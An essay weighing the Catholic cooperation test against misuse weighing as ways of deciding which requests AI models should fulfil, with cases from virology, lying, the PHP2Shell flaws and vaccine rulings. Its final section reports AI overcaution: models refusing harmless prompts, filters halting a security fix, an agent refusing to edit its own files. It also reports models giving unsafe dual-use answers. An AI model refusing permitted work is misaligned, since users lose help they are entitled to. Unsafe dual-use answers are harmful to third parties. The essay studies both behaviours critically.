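Suppose a user asks how viruses pass from animals to people. Farmers, nurses and voters all have good reasons to know, and the general explanation is in any introductory textbook. The answer also has a very small chance of starting someone on the way to causing an epidemic.

If closeness were the only test, the assistant's answer would be about as remote as help can be, because the person would still need years of training, a laboratory, the right materials and a decision to kill strangers. Curiosity would then be enough reason to answer.

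Weighing can give the opposite result. Suppose one answer in ten billion contributes decisively to an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is then $1,000 per answer, far more than the answer is worth to most people who ask for it. If the chance were one in ten trillion, the expected harm would be only $1, and the answer would probably be worth giving. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to distinguish these two cases, so the verdict depends on a number the developer has to make up.

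The sum also leaves out the chance that the same explanation could start someone on the way to preventing an epidemic. Far more people study viruses to stop epidemics than to cause them, so the general explanation probably does more good than harm once a developer counts that benefit.

Liguori requires the reason for helping to be proportionate to the gravity of the wrong, so the cooperation test does not allow every remote answer. A reason good enough for remote help with a burglary may be too weak for equally remote help with mass murder. Curiosity may justify explaining how a lock works, but a detailed account of what makes some viruses deadlier than others needs a better reason, such as medical study.

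The condition doesn't mention likelihood, which is a serious weakness. The wrong is equally grave whether an answer has a one in ten chance of contributing to an epidemic or a one in ten billion chance, so the condition, taken literally, would treat both answers alike and require teachers to have a very grave reason to teach elementary biology.

Grisez corrects this by including likelihood in his list of considerations. He also weighs the reason for helping against all the reasons for not helping, whereas Liguori weighs it against gravity and closeness, which only partly determine those reasons. With these changes, the test covers nearly everything a developer would consider.

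The remaining difference is that cooperation requires a wrongdoer. If a well-meaning student uses an answer carelessly and causes an outbreak by accident, the assistant hasn't helped anyone carry out a wrongful plan, so the grades of cooperation barely apply. A developer that weighs all the harm from its answers would count the accident's harm in full. Catholic moralists have general rules about accepting bad side effects that would cover this case, but the cooperation test doesn't include them. This gap matters for dangerous biology because careless users are a risk as well as malicious ones.

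OpenAI avoids estimating tiny chances by limiting how much detail its assistant may give. The assistant may confirm that the Ebola virus is on the US government's list of specially regulated pathogens, but OpenAI wants it to refuse outright if a user asks how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger quantity. The cooperation test supports the same boundary. A general explanation is remote because an attacker would still have so much work to do, and giving instructions does part of that work for them.

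### A petty lie to an employer

The opposite problem arises with the user who is going to the beach and wants an email telling his manager he is ill. The harm is small but nearly certain, and drafting the email fails the test just as drafting Paul's letter does.

How small the lie is makes no difference, because the seriousness of the wrong matters only when the helper weighs his reasons. Grisez notes that people rarely ask about cooperation in minor wrongs, but says any account of cooperation applies to them too.

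Weighing would allow the email. The employer loses a day's work, the user could have written the two sentences himself, and the day off may do him good. OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour probably doesn't apply, since a false excuse to a manager is rarely a crime.

OpenAI has also explained why it doesn't want its assistant to police users' morals more generally. If its models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and it would break OpenAI's rules if it dwelt on the need to justify such a business ethically.

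The tobacco plan and the email pose different problems for the cooperation test. A developer who thinks adults may buy and sell cigarettes has no reason to apply the test to the plan. Most people would admit that lying to the manager is at least slightly wrong, but they would disagree with Grisez about whether a wrong can be too slight to matter.

Grisez has another argument for being strict. He says that people who regularly tell small lies for convenience can hardly expect to judge well whether to cooperate when honesty is at stake, because the habit distorts how they see the facts. This argument is about a person's character and applies only loosely to software. A developer might worry instead about the number of lies. If assistants write plausible excuses for millions of people, managers may stop believing excuses, and employees who really are ill will suffer. But a developer can weigh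 that harm like any other, and it seems too small to justify refusing.

An absolute rule against helping with lies also has much worse results than a missed day's work. A woman preparing to leave a violent husband may need a message telling him she is working late. The assistant couldn't write it under the strict rule, while weighing would easily allow it. Weighing seems to give the better answer in both cases. The assistant can still suggest that the man going to the beach ask for a day's leave, which is honest and might work.

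### Finding flaws in software

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers call PHP2Shell. The flaws let an outsider run programs on other people's servers without logging in.

The history of the flaws matters for judging the AI's help. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem.

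According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif found one of the two flaws in August 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit of PHP's code that OpenAI funded. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently some weeks later using Google's and OpenAI's models.

Calif's request passes the cooperation test. The firm wanted the flaws repaired, so the assistant wasn't helping anyone do wrong. Attackers might later misuse what Calif learned, but they would first have to get hold of it, so the help was remote from any attack. There was also a very strong reason to help, because the flaws were more than a decade old and attackers could have found them too. Weighing gives the same answer, since repairing most of the web is worth a great deal.

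The usual compromise of leaving out operational detail wouldn't have worked here. From a general warning that some of the code looked dangerous, the maintainers would have learned little more than they knew in 2024, when they did nothing. The 2026 answer added a demonstration that an attack could succeed, which was the most dangerous part of the answer but also got the flaws repaired.

The uplift was probably large. In Tredger (2026), *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy says that the earlier researchers were right to worry but lacked the skill to work out an attack without AI. But Constantin reports that Calif, which used only generally available models and no special tools, thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker with similar knowledge could have used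 the same models. OpenAI was more optimistic, concluding that AI can give defenders time to repair flaws before criminals find them.

In this case the defenders had less time than they had planned for. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the publication date agreed by the researchers and maintainers. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions.

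Some attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI assistance and took control of 25 servers. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. Still, Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking.

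The leak counts against the research, and a developer has to consider the risk of one when deciding whether to support such work. But the break-ins don't show that helping Calif was a mistake. Wiz found the same flaws within weeks, so refusing Calif would probably have delayed their discovery only briefly, and whoever found them next might not have told the maintainers.

Under both methods, the verdict also depends on who receives the results. A private report to the maintainers is remote from an attack. Publishing a working attack before the repair is ready is proximate, because a stranger then only has to choose a target and run it. Publishing it then also raises the expected harm without helping the maintainers much. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) therefore sets out how the company reports flaws to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes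 the programme that paid for Calif's audit. Each project begins in consultation with the maintainer, and security engineers check the findings before passing them on and help to write and test the repairs.

An anonymous user who asks for a working attack on PHP is harder to judge, because he may be a thief or a researcher like Calif. The help would be proximate and the possible harm very grave, so the test requires a grave reason, and an unsupported claim to be a researcher isn't enough. A developer that weighs harms would also be cautious, since a single attacker could damage thousands of sites. Both methods support restricting this kind of help to people whose identity and permission the developer has checked. The assistant can still help anyone repair a flaw in their own code.

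### The verdicts compared

The two methods give the same answers about software flaws and about the curious user's question on the volume of a bomb. In the other cases their answers differ at least in part, and the table gives the difference in principle behind each.

| Case | Cooperation test | Misuse weighing | Why they agree or differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of a bomb, no purpose stated | Answer | Answer | They agree, because there is no known wrong and almost no uplift |
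| Volume of a bomb, user means to build it | Refuse | No clear verdict, though OpenAI refuses | The test requires a good reason to help, while weighing considers what difference the help makes |
| Fraudulent letter to translate for an unknown user | Refuse if the user probably means to send it | Translate, because he already has the text | Under the test, writing part of the wrong matters even if it adds little |
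| Facts that anyone can look up, bad purpose stated | Refuse, unless the help is remote and there is some good reason for it | Little reason to refuse, if he really would find them anyway | Availability weakens the case for refusing but is not a reason to help |
| General science with a tiny chance of catastrophe | Answer, but require a better reason as gravity rises | Possibly refuse, depending on a chance that nobody knows | Weighing multiplies chance by damage and counts accidents, while the test grades closeness and counts only wrongs |
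| Petty lie to an employer | Refuse | Write it | Under the test, a small harm doesn't excuse an intention to deceive |
| Software flaws, for researchers working with the maintainers | Help | Help | They agree, because the benefit is great and any attack is remote |
| A working attack, for an anonymous user | Refuse | Refuse | They agree, because the help is proximate and the possible harm is very grave |

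## Does closeness matter once gravity and likelihood are counted?

A developer that weighs the gravity and likelihood of misuse could accept most of the cooperation test but object to its questions about closeness. The number of steps between an answer and a harm affects how likely the harm is. A would-be burglar with an even chance of completing each step succeeds about 3 per cent of the time if he has five steps left, and half the time if he has one. If the developer has already estimated his chance of success, treating closeness as a further reason to refuse would count those steps twice.

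Grading closeness is a rough way of weighing misuse if closeness is only a sign of likely harm, and it is then useful mainly to people who have no figures for gravity and likelihood. But if closeness matters in itself, the two methods differ in kind, because a developer with perfect figures could still overlook a reason to refuse.

### The case for closeness

The textbook authors made closeness central to judging whether a reason was proportionate, and hospital ethicists turned this into practical advice. Keenan and Kopfensteiner tell cooperators to stay as remote from the wrong as they can, but they say this is "simply to avoid any cause of scandal". Scandal is itself a bad effect, so a developer that had already counted it among the harms would have no further reason to stay remote.

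Keenan and Kopfensteiner have a better argument when they distinguish cooperation from double effect, the traditional principle for acts that have both a good and a bad effect. In double effect, they say, the harm happens only if the person acts. A cooperator is dealing with someone who will do wrong with or without him, so he needs guidance on how to limit his own part in it. Weighing can't supply that guidance. If refusing would change nothing, helping adds no expected harm, yet the helper may still have a reason to stay out of it. The legal philosopher John Gardner also describes a part of morality that concerns one's own participation in wrongs that are going to happen anyway. (Gardner thinks that accomplices always make some difference to the wrong, which other philosophers deny.)

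The philosopher David Oderberg gives the fullest defence of counting closeness. Unlike Keenan and Kopfensteiner, he treats cooperation as a case of double effect in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality* (2017). He asks for a more serious reason as the harm becomes graver or more probable, and also as the help becomes closer or harder to replace. He thinks closeness matters even after likelihood is counted, because a close helper shares too much of the wrongdoer's guilt. Such help has an "executive character", meaning that it comes near to carrying out the wrong.

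In one of his examples, a man named Victor sets up a distant roadblock so that a terrorist can plant a bomb. Even if Victor does this weeks beforehand, his help is proximate because so few significant steps remain, so closeness doesn't depend on physical distance or time. But the example doesn't separate closeness from likelihood, since having few steps left also makes the explosion more likely.

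Oderberg's discussion of two Scottish midwives better separates closeness from gravity and likelihood. The midwives objected to supervising and supporting staff who carried out abortions, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the law excused them only from taking part in the procedure itself. Oderberg would call managing the night shift remote cooperation, because a ward needs shifts whether or not it performs abortions, but would call booking in a particular patient for an abortion proximate, because it sets that abortion in motion.

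Suppose the hospital could replace either midwife within minutes, so neither's refusal would prevent anything. The midwife who makes the booking still seems more involved than the shift manager, and likelihood can't explain why. Her act is directed at one particular abortion, while the shift manager's would make sense even if there were no abortions.

Flannery uses a similar idea, but to separate formal from material cooperation. He imagines a receptionist who keeps people out of an operating room during an abortion, as he does during every procedure. The receptionist's act makes sense without reference to the abortion, so he cooperates only materially. Flannery still thinks the receptionist's closeness to the abortion could make it wrong for him to stay if he could just as well work elsewhere.

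Flannery also complains that theories of cooperation concentrate on the helper and the wrongdoer and never mention the person they injure. He prefers Aquinas's approach, which was to ask who was responsible for an injustice and how much each owed the victim. This strengthens the case for closeness. Suppose a print shop and a stationer both know that Paul plans to defraud his aunt Ruth. The stationer sells him the paper and the shop prints the letter, and he could replace either of them in ten minutes. Ruth could reasonably hold more against the print shop, because it produced the letter that deceived her.

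### The secretary and the cross

Grisez would explain Ruth's reaction differently. In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, he argues that closeness matters only when it comes with another reason not to help. Close helpers are more likely to be tempted into further wrongdoing, to encourage the wrongdoer and to set a bad example. They also find it harder to speak out against the wrong. Grisez thinks that once a helper has considered these reasons, closeness gives no further reason to refuse.

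Grisez supports this with two examples, aimed at textbook authors who allowed immediate material cooperation only when an instrumental good such as money was at stake. In the first, a secretary types her employer's lies. Her help is immediate, and truth and integrity are at stake, but Grisez thinks she may sometimes type them.

A defender of closeness can say that the secretary ought to refuse, in which case the example proves nothing. Or he can say that typing dictated words is only proximate cooperation, since her employer composes and sends the lie, and that her need for wages may be reason enough to do it. The second answer wouldn't excuse an assistant that writes Paul's letter, because the assistant composes the lie itself.

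The second example is Jesus carrying his cross. Grisez says that part of the injustice done to Jesus was parading him to Calvary as a criminal, and that Jesus cooperated immediately in this by carrying the cross. A life was at stake, not just property. Christians believe that Jesus did nothing wrong, so for them the textbook rule must be false.

Reformed Books Online, a Protestant website, classes the same act as indirect cooperation because Jesus dragged the cross towards the place of execution but did not execute himself. The soldier who hammered in the nails, by contrast, cooperated immediately. This classification is right about the execution but doesn't answer Grisez, who is talking about the parade.

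A better objection is that Jesus was the victim. People may put up with wrongs to themselves that they may not help to inflict on others. Nobody thinks a man who hands his wallet to a mugger is the mugger's accomplice. The example may refute the textbook rule as Grisez states it, but we can learn little from it about the case of Ruth, who would suffer from what Paul and his helpers did.

The two examples also don't establish Grisez's conclusion that closeness counts for nothing. They show at most that closeness isn't always decisive, but a consideration can count without being decisive. To establish his conclusion, he would need two cases that differ only in closeness.

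The print shop and the stationer come close to that. Suppose Ruth never learns who supplied what, Paul takes no encouragement from either business, and neither is tempted to help him again. The difference between the two businesses then seems much smaller, which favours Grisez. Many people would still see some difference, because the print shop made something whose only purpose was to deceive Ruth. But the cooperation test would account for that without measuring closeness, since producing the letter is part of carrying out the fraud.

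Closeness probably matters in itself when help is immediate, because the help is then part of the wrong. Between proximate and remote help, closeness looks more like a sign of other factors, such as the likelihood of harm. A developer can reasonably keep a fixed rule against writing fraudulent letters and treat the other grades of closeness as estimates that better evidence may correct. If the developer learned that a seemingly remote explanation was the one thing most swindlers lacked, it should restrict the explanation, however many steps remained before the fraud.

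Closeness may also be a weaker sign for software than for people. An assistant has no ambitions like those that led Helen to improve her employer's lies. Its answers can still encourage a wrongdoer or offend a victim, but a developer can count those effects separately.

### Why Grisez still won't add up the harms

Grisez denies that closeness matters in itself, but he doesn't accept misuse weighing. He rules out formal cooperation and acts that are wrong in themselves before he compares anything, and he denies that anyone can measure the remaining benefits and harms on a single scale.

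Grisez's opponents here are the proportionalists, Catholic theologians who held that a good enough outcome could justify exceptions to moral rules such as the ban on lying. They said they were only extending the idea of a proportionate reason, which everyone already accepted for material cooperation. Grisez replies that their method requires measuring goods by a common standard, and he thinks no such standard exists, even for two instances of the same kind of good. In his view, a person's fulfilment is not a collection of items with values attached.

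*Christian Moral Principles* describes two parents discussing, on the evening before Thanksgiving, whether to have a leisurely family breakfast the next morning or get the children dressed early for a special church service. They can't settle it by working out which option contains more good. Richard McCormick, a Jesuit proportionalist, pointed out that people who make such choices do rank the goods, and so put them on one scale. Grisez agrees, but says that the ranking comes with the choice, so it comes too late to tell them which choice is right.

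Grisez's method is to compare the whole case for acting with the whole case against, which he likens to judging a hypothesis. A detective can conclude that the evidence points to the butler without assigning a number to each clue.

McCormick later said that he too had meant a prudent comparison of arguments, not a calculation. Grisez answers that anyone who still wants to produce the most good and the least harm has to measure them, whatever he calls the procedure. A reader could fairly raise the same objection to Grisez's own comparison. He answers that a prudent person compares each argument with the whole of a good human life, which takes good character as well as information. This is coherent, but it makes his verdicts hard for others to check.

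Grisez's objection applies to the step in the lock calculation that turns a burglary victim's loss and a curious person's satisfaction into sums of money. He accepts some comparisons, since he ranks injuries and counts victims in his own list of considerations.

### The reply from policy

The people who write an assistant's rules can't avoid such comparisons as easily as the parents can. Their rules apply to millions of similar questions, and each rule implies how many refusals they would accept to prevent a given harm, whether or not they state a number. If a rule turns away a million honest people a year and prevents one death, they have in effect decided that saving one life is worth leaving a million questions unanswered.

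Grisez could repeat his answer to McCormick, that the rate of exchange results from the decision and can't justify it. But a developer makes many such decisions, and they can conflict. Suppose its assistant refuses a million harmless questions on one subject to prevent one death, but answers everything on another subject, where refusing 2,000 questions would prevent two deaths. If the assistant instead answered the million questions and refused the 2,000, there would be one fewer death and 998,000 more questions would be answered.

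The second arrangement is better in both deaths and refusals, as long as the questions matter about equally to the people who ask them. Grisez could accept this argument, because it doesn't require weighing lives against refusals. A developer that never counted either would be unlikely to notice the conflict.

The argument shows that a developer's rules should be consistent with one another, but someone still has to decide how many questions an assistant should leave unanswered to save one life. Grisez's advice to look at the matter from the position of each person affected is a reasonable way to begin. Developers therefore need figures, but they can't derive a complete set of rules from them.

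### Do experts apply the grades alike?

Even if closeness is only a sign, it could be a useful one, provided people read it the same way. But Grisez reports that the textbook authors never agreed on precise criteria for separating proximate from remote cooperation, and reached little or no consensus on the rules that some of them based on closeness.

They also disagreed about immediate cooperation. Some thought it was always formal. Many thought it could be material but disagreed about whether it was ever permissible. The Dominicans John McHugh and Charles Callan described several cases of immediate material cooperation that they considered acceptable, some of which involved no duress.

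The disagreement extends to the standard examples. Liguori thought that a servant who carries his master's love letters cooperates formally, whereas Keenan and Kopfensteiner say that theologians had for centuries regarded carrying the letters as morally indifferent. Klueg places an anaesthetist closer to a wrongful operation than a nurse who prepares the instruments. Oderberg places someone who hands the surgeon an instrument closer than someone who gives the anaesthetic. (Handing over an instrument is a little closer than preparing it, which may account for part of the difference.)

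Oderberg thinks some of the confusion comes from treating closeness as absolute. In his view, an act is proximate or remote only in comparison with other acts. Giving the anaesthetic is remote compared with handing over an instrument, but proximate compared with bringing the patient a meal before the operation. Two theologians could therefore agree about all three acts, yet one might call giving the anaesthetic proximate and the other call it remote.

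That doesn't explain every dispute. The Little Sisters of the Poor, an order of Catholic nuns, objected to a US rule that employers' health insurance must cover contraception. The government let them opt out by signing a form, after which their insurer or plan administrator would arrange the coverage without them. The nuns refused to sign because they thought the form itself would trigger the coverage.

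Oderberg considers signing the form acceptable. He compares the nuns to a pacifist who registers as a conscientious objector, knowing that the army will draft someone else. He says opting out is a way of getting free of a wrong, the opposite of carrying one out. Flannery reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He notes that, according to its own wording, the original form was an instrument under which the insurance plan operated, so signing it would be like ordering the coverage or expressly consenting to it. He thinks signing would make the nuns more than cooperators, because they would have started the process.

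Both men know the doctrine thoroughly and were judging a signature on a form. They disagree about what the signature does, and a more precise scale of closeness would not settle that.

The US bishops ran into the same difficulty when they wrote their 1994 appendix on cooperation. According to Keenan and Kopfensteiner, one draft included cases supplied by several experts, but it caused so much controversy among the bishops that it never went out for consultation. The bishops could agree on the wording of general principles more easily than on how to apply them, and they eventually approved a page of principles with no cases.

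### Three Vatican verdicts on vaccines

Vaccines are an unusually good test, because Vatican bodies judged nearly the same question three times in fifteen years. Manufacturers grow the viruses for some vaccines in cell lines, which are cells that keep multiplying in a laboratory. Some of these lines began with tissue from foetuses aborted decades ago, and Catholics who oppose abortion asked whether they could use vaccines made with those lines.

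The Pontifical Academy for Life answered in 2005, focusing mainly on the vaccine for rubella, a disease that can kill or disable a child in the womb. It published a shorter note in 2017, which its media manager, Fabrizio Mastrofini, quotes at length in a letter to The B.C. Catholic. In December 2020 the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, addressed Covid-19 vaccines in its *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines*.

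| | Users' cooperation in the abortion | When people may use the vaccine | What else they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2005** | Very remote, and mainly passive | Temporarily, if there is no acceptable alternative and the danger to health is considerable | Object, and press for other vaccines |
| **2017** | None that is morally relevant | Whenever doctors recommend it | Vaccinate, to protect children and the public |
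| **2020** | Remote and passive | If no irreproachable vaccine is available and the danger is grave | Oppose abortion. Anyone who refuses the vaccine must avoid spreading the disease |

The facts hardly changed between the first two texts. The Catholic Register's *Academy for Life encourages Catholic parents to vaccinate children* (2019) reports that the 2017 note concerned cell lines from foetuses aborted in 1964 and 1966, the same two lines discussed in the 2005 text. The 2017 note mentions medical advances and says the lines are now "very distant" from the abortions. But they were already about forty years old in 2005, and it is hard to see why another twelve years would turn very remote cooperation into none.

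The Academy changed how it classified the act. In 2005 it used nearly the whole set of grades and distinguished two wrongs, the original abortion and the marketing of vaccines made from it. Parents' cooperation was very remote in the first but immediate, at least passively, in the second. In its 2017 note, the Academy considered only whether any morally relevant link to abortion remained, and decided that none did.

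In 2020 the doctrinal office faced a new disease, Covid-19, and vaccines that depended on other cell lines. Yet it returned to the older category of remote passive cooperation and again required a grave danger. It listed the 2017 note among the earlier guidance without explaining the difference. Eight days later the Holy See Press Office (2020) published a text that cited the new note and quoted the 2017 finding that there was no morally relevant cooperation.

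Flannery rejects the classification in the 2005 and 2020 texts. He agrees with the 2017 note that there is no cooperation, but for a different reason. He argues that the Covid-19 vaccine makers can't be cooperating because cooperation needs somebody to cooperate with, and they have no connection with whoever performed the abortions or created the cell lines. He still sees reasons to prefer other vaccines, including respect for the dead children, but accepts that Catholics may use these.

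All three texts allowed parents to use the vaccine if their child faced a serious disease and no other vaccine was available. The choice of category affected the advice mainly when the danger was slight or an alternative existed. In those cases, the 2005 and 2020 texts told people to avoid the vaccine, and the 2017 note did not.

### Asking a model to apply the grades

Experts with the same training have graded the same act differently, so developers who want a model to label requests as proximate or remote have no agreed set of correct labels to train or test it on. Even a model that labelled requests consistently might only be reproducing how one school of thought classifies them.

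The developer would do better to check what the model does. Two reviewers may disagree about whether an explanation of burglar alarms is proximate or remote and still agree that the assistant should give it. If they disagree about whether the assistant should give it, the developer needs to settle that case in its rules.

It can also ask the model easier questions. Following Oderberg, it could ask which of two possible answers is closer to the harm, since this is often clear even when it's hard to label either one. An outline of how alarms work is plainly further from a burglary than instructions for disabling a particular alarm. The model can also list what the user would still have to find, make or decide after reading the answer, which people can check more easily than the word "remote".

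The 2005 vaccine text suggests identifying the wrong before judging how closely the help is connected to it. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a woman's unlisted home address. Providing the address would be remote from any assault that might follow, but it would itself invade her privacy. A model that considered only the assault could give out the address far too readily.

A developer also has to decide what the assistant should do when the grade stays uncertain. Oderberg says that someone in doubt should not cooperate. Grisez allows either course once the person has honestly tried to resolve the doubt. The choice makes little difference to a nurse who faces one such case in a career. But if an assistant received a billion requests and was unsure about one in a hundred, Oderberg's rule would make it refuse ten million, and most of the people it refused would probably have meant no harm.

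## Would the test reduce needless refusals?

An assistant over-refuses when it declines a request it should have fulfilled. Many people complained about this in 2026. Whether the cooperation test would reduce over-refusal depends on why the assistant refused, since some refusals come from misreading a harmless request and others from a deliberate policy.

### Who complains, and what it costs them

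Security specialists are among the loudest critics of needless refusals. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for easy ways to make his own product more secure. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he complains that this takes several business days and requires an identity document, with no guarantee of approval. He adds that criminals use models without safeguards.

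Specialists who have an exemption complain too. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says verified researchers can get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal to the same request on different days. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in the report that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some teams have moved to open models run on their own computers. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack in real time, while the attackers work without such limits.

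*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers now use AI models to run chains of programs that design proteins, and that a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Claude Fable 5, a powerful model from 2026, isn't yet usable for professional biology research, because it passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. The same post promises clinicians more help with clinical tasks, and everyone else fewer interruptions when they ask about symptoms or lab results. That suggests the earlier filters hindered both groups, but there is little other evidence about clinicians.

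Ordinary users have mostly complained about refusals of harmless writing. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that an August update to Google's Gemini app made it block stories, role-play and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The site exists to document AI's downsides and relies on users' accounts, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

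Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses out of caution, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Mowshowitz defends this trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He estimates that the filters send about 5 per cent of a typical user's requests to the weaker Opus model. He argues that an unfiltered Fable was never a realistic option, so without the filters people would have had Opus for everything.

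His argument is convincing for most users, who lose little when a weaker model occasionally answers. It is less convincing for the engineer whose repair stopped halfway, or for outside testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

You can't tell from complaints how common over-refusal is, because people rarely post about requests that went smoothly. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. Over-refusal seems worst in technical fields where the same knowledge can be used for both attack and defence.

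### Alarming words with no wrong in view

Early research on needless refusals focused on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes a 2024 benchmark called XSTest, which used 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that models with better safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

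Developers have since reduced this kind of refusal. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, reports 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model in its standard mode, and 31 per cent fewer when the model reasoned at length before answering. In Anthropic's example of an unnecessary refusal, a user asks which buildings in the video game Minecraft would cause the most casualties if destroyed, and the assistant declines to discuss harming others.

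Anthropic counted a refusal as unnecessary if a different model, trying to be as helpful as possible, answered the same prompt without breaking Anthropic's policies. This is a sensible way to find refusals the policies don't require, but it can't show that a policy is itself too strict, because refusals that follow such a policy count as appropriate. The percentages are also relative, so a model that had needlessly refused 20 prompts in every 1,000 would still needlessly refuse 11 after a 45 per cent cut.

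Newer models have refused harmless work for new reasons. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that sets research tasks for AI agents, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for suspicious code written by a stranger. In those cases it treated them as needing a malware check and refused to edit them, so it made no progress.

The cooperation test should remove refusals like these, because nobody can cooperate in a wrong that doesn't exist. If an assistant had to name the wrong and the likely wrongdoer before refusing, it would have nothing to name for the Minecraft buildings, the Markdown question, its own files or the engineer's one-line repair.

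He would still have trouble when he also asks whether attackers could adapt published exploits for use against his services. A working answer would be proximate help to anyone who was lying about owning the product, so under the test he would again have to provide evidence that he owns it.

Another obstacle is that Fable's filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen each prompt before it reaches the model, so a rule the model has learned can't change which prompts they block. Anthropic would have to train the classifiers themselves to look for a likely wrong, and a program that sorts messages by subject may not reliably distinguish repairing a flaw from exploiting it.

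### General knowledge and remote help

The next group of refusals concerns knowledge that could contribute only remotely to a serious wrong. Weidener and colleagues measured these in biology with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, each set requesting the same kind of work on different targets. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to an ordinary human protein, to a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government specially regulates. Nineteen models responded to every prompt five times.

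The most permissive models refused fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts and the strictest refused about 95 per cent. Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. The researchers measured this by subtracting each model's refusal rate on the benign prompts from its rate on the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20, from the company xAI, had the widest gap, at 79 percentage points, but ranked seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 65 per cent smaller than that of earlier versions. It was no better than they were at catching dual-use prompts, so it must have refused more benign ones.

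This measure assumes that a good model refuses the dual-use prompts, which is doubtful. The prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that sticks to a toxin, for example, could lead to a treatment and is of little obvious use to a poisoner. Under the cooperation test, the assistant would probably help, because any contribution to an attack would be remote and the reason for helping is good. A request to make the toxin more durable would be much closer to an attack. The test therefore depends on what someone could do with the answer, whereas the models refused more often when the prompt named a more dangerous organism.

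Fewer refusals would not always be an improvement. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that asked for help with making something more harmful and mentioned no protective purpose. Eight models refused at least 95 per cent of the time, but three refused only once in 75 attempts. (The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, that may itself benefit from more permissive models.)

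*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about general answers. The paper uses 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Every set has benign, dual-use and malicious versions, plus four rewordings of the dual-use one, for a total of 805 prompts. In an invented set about burglar alarms, a building manager might ask how to find the weak points in his own system, someone else might ask without giving a reason, and a third person might mention a break-in.

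Twenty models answered the prompts, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored all the answers. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and an unsafe answer got 0, much as in OpenAI's safe-completion training. The average score was 0.42, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 0.56. A perfect score isn't possible, because there is often little safe help to give with a malicious request. But the average on the dual-use prompts alone was only 0.48.

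The models hardly ever refused the dual-use prompts outright, so over-refusal can't explain the low scores. They lost most of their points by giving unsafe answers. This seems to conflict with the biologists' complaints, but the two studies covered different subjects and mostly different models. Over-refusal may be common only in a few technical fields and in models from a few developers. The table shows how the models answered the dual-use prompts.

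| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

The figure for general discussion counts against the cooperation test, which treats general explanations as remote and usually allows them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because models may give more general answers when a prompt is especially risky. The scoring was also imperfect. On dual-use answers, the grader's harm ratings differed from human reviewers' by an average of 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale, more than the reviewers differed from one another. But Uppaal and colleagues' explanation is plausible. An answer that gives no steps can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point, which may be all the user was missing.

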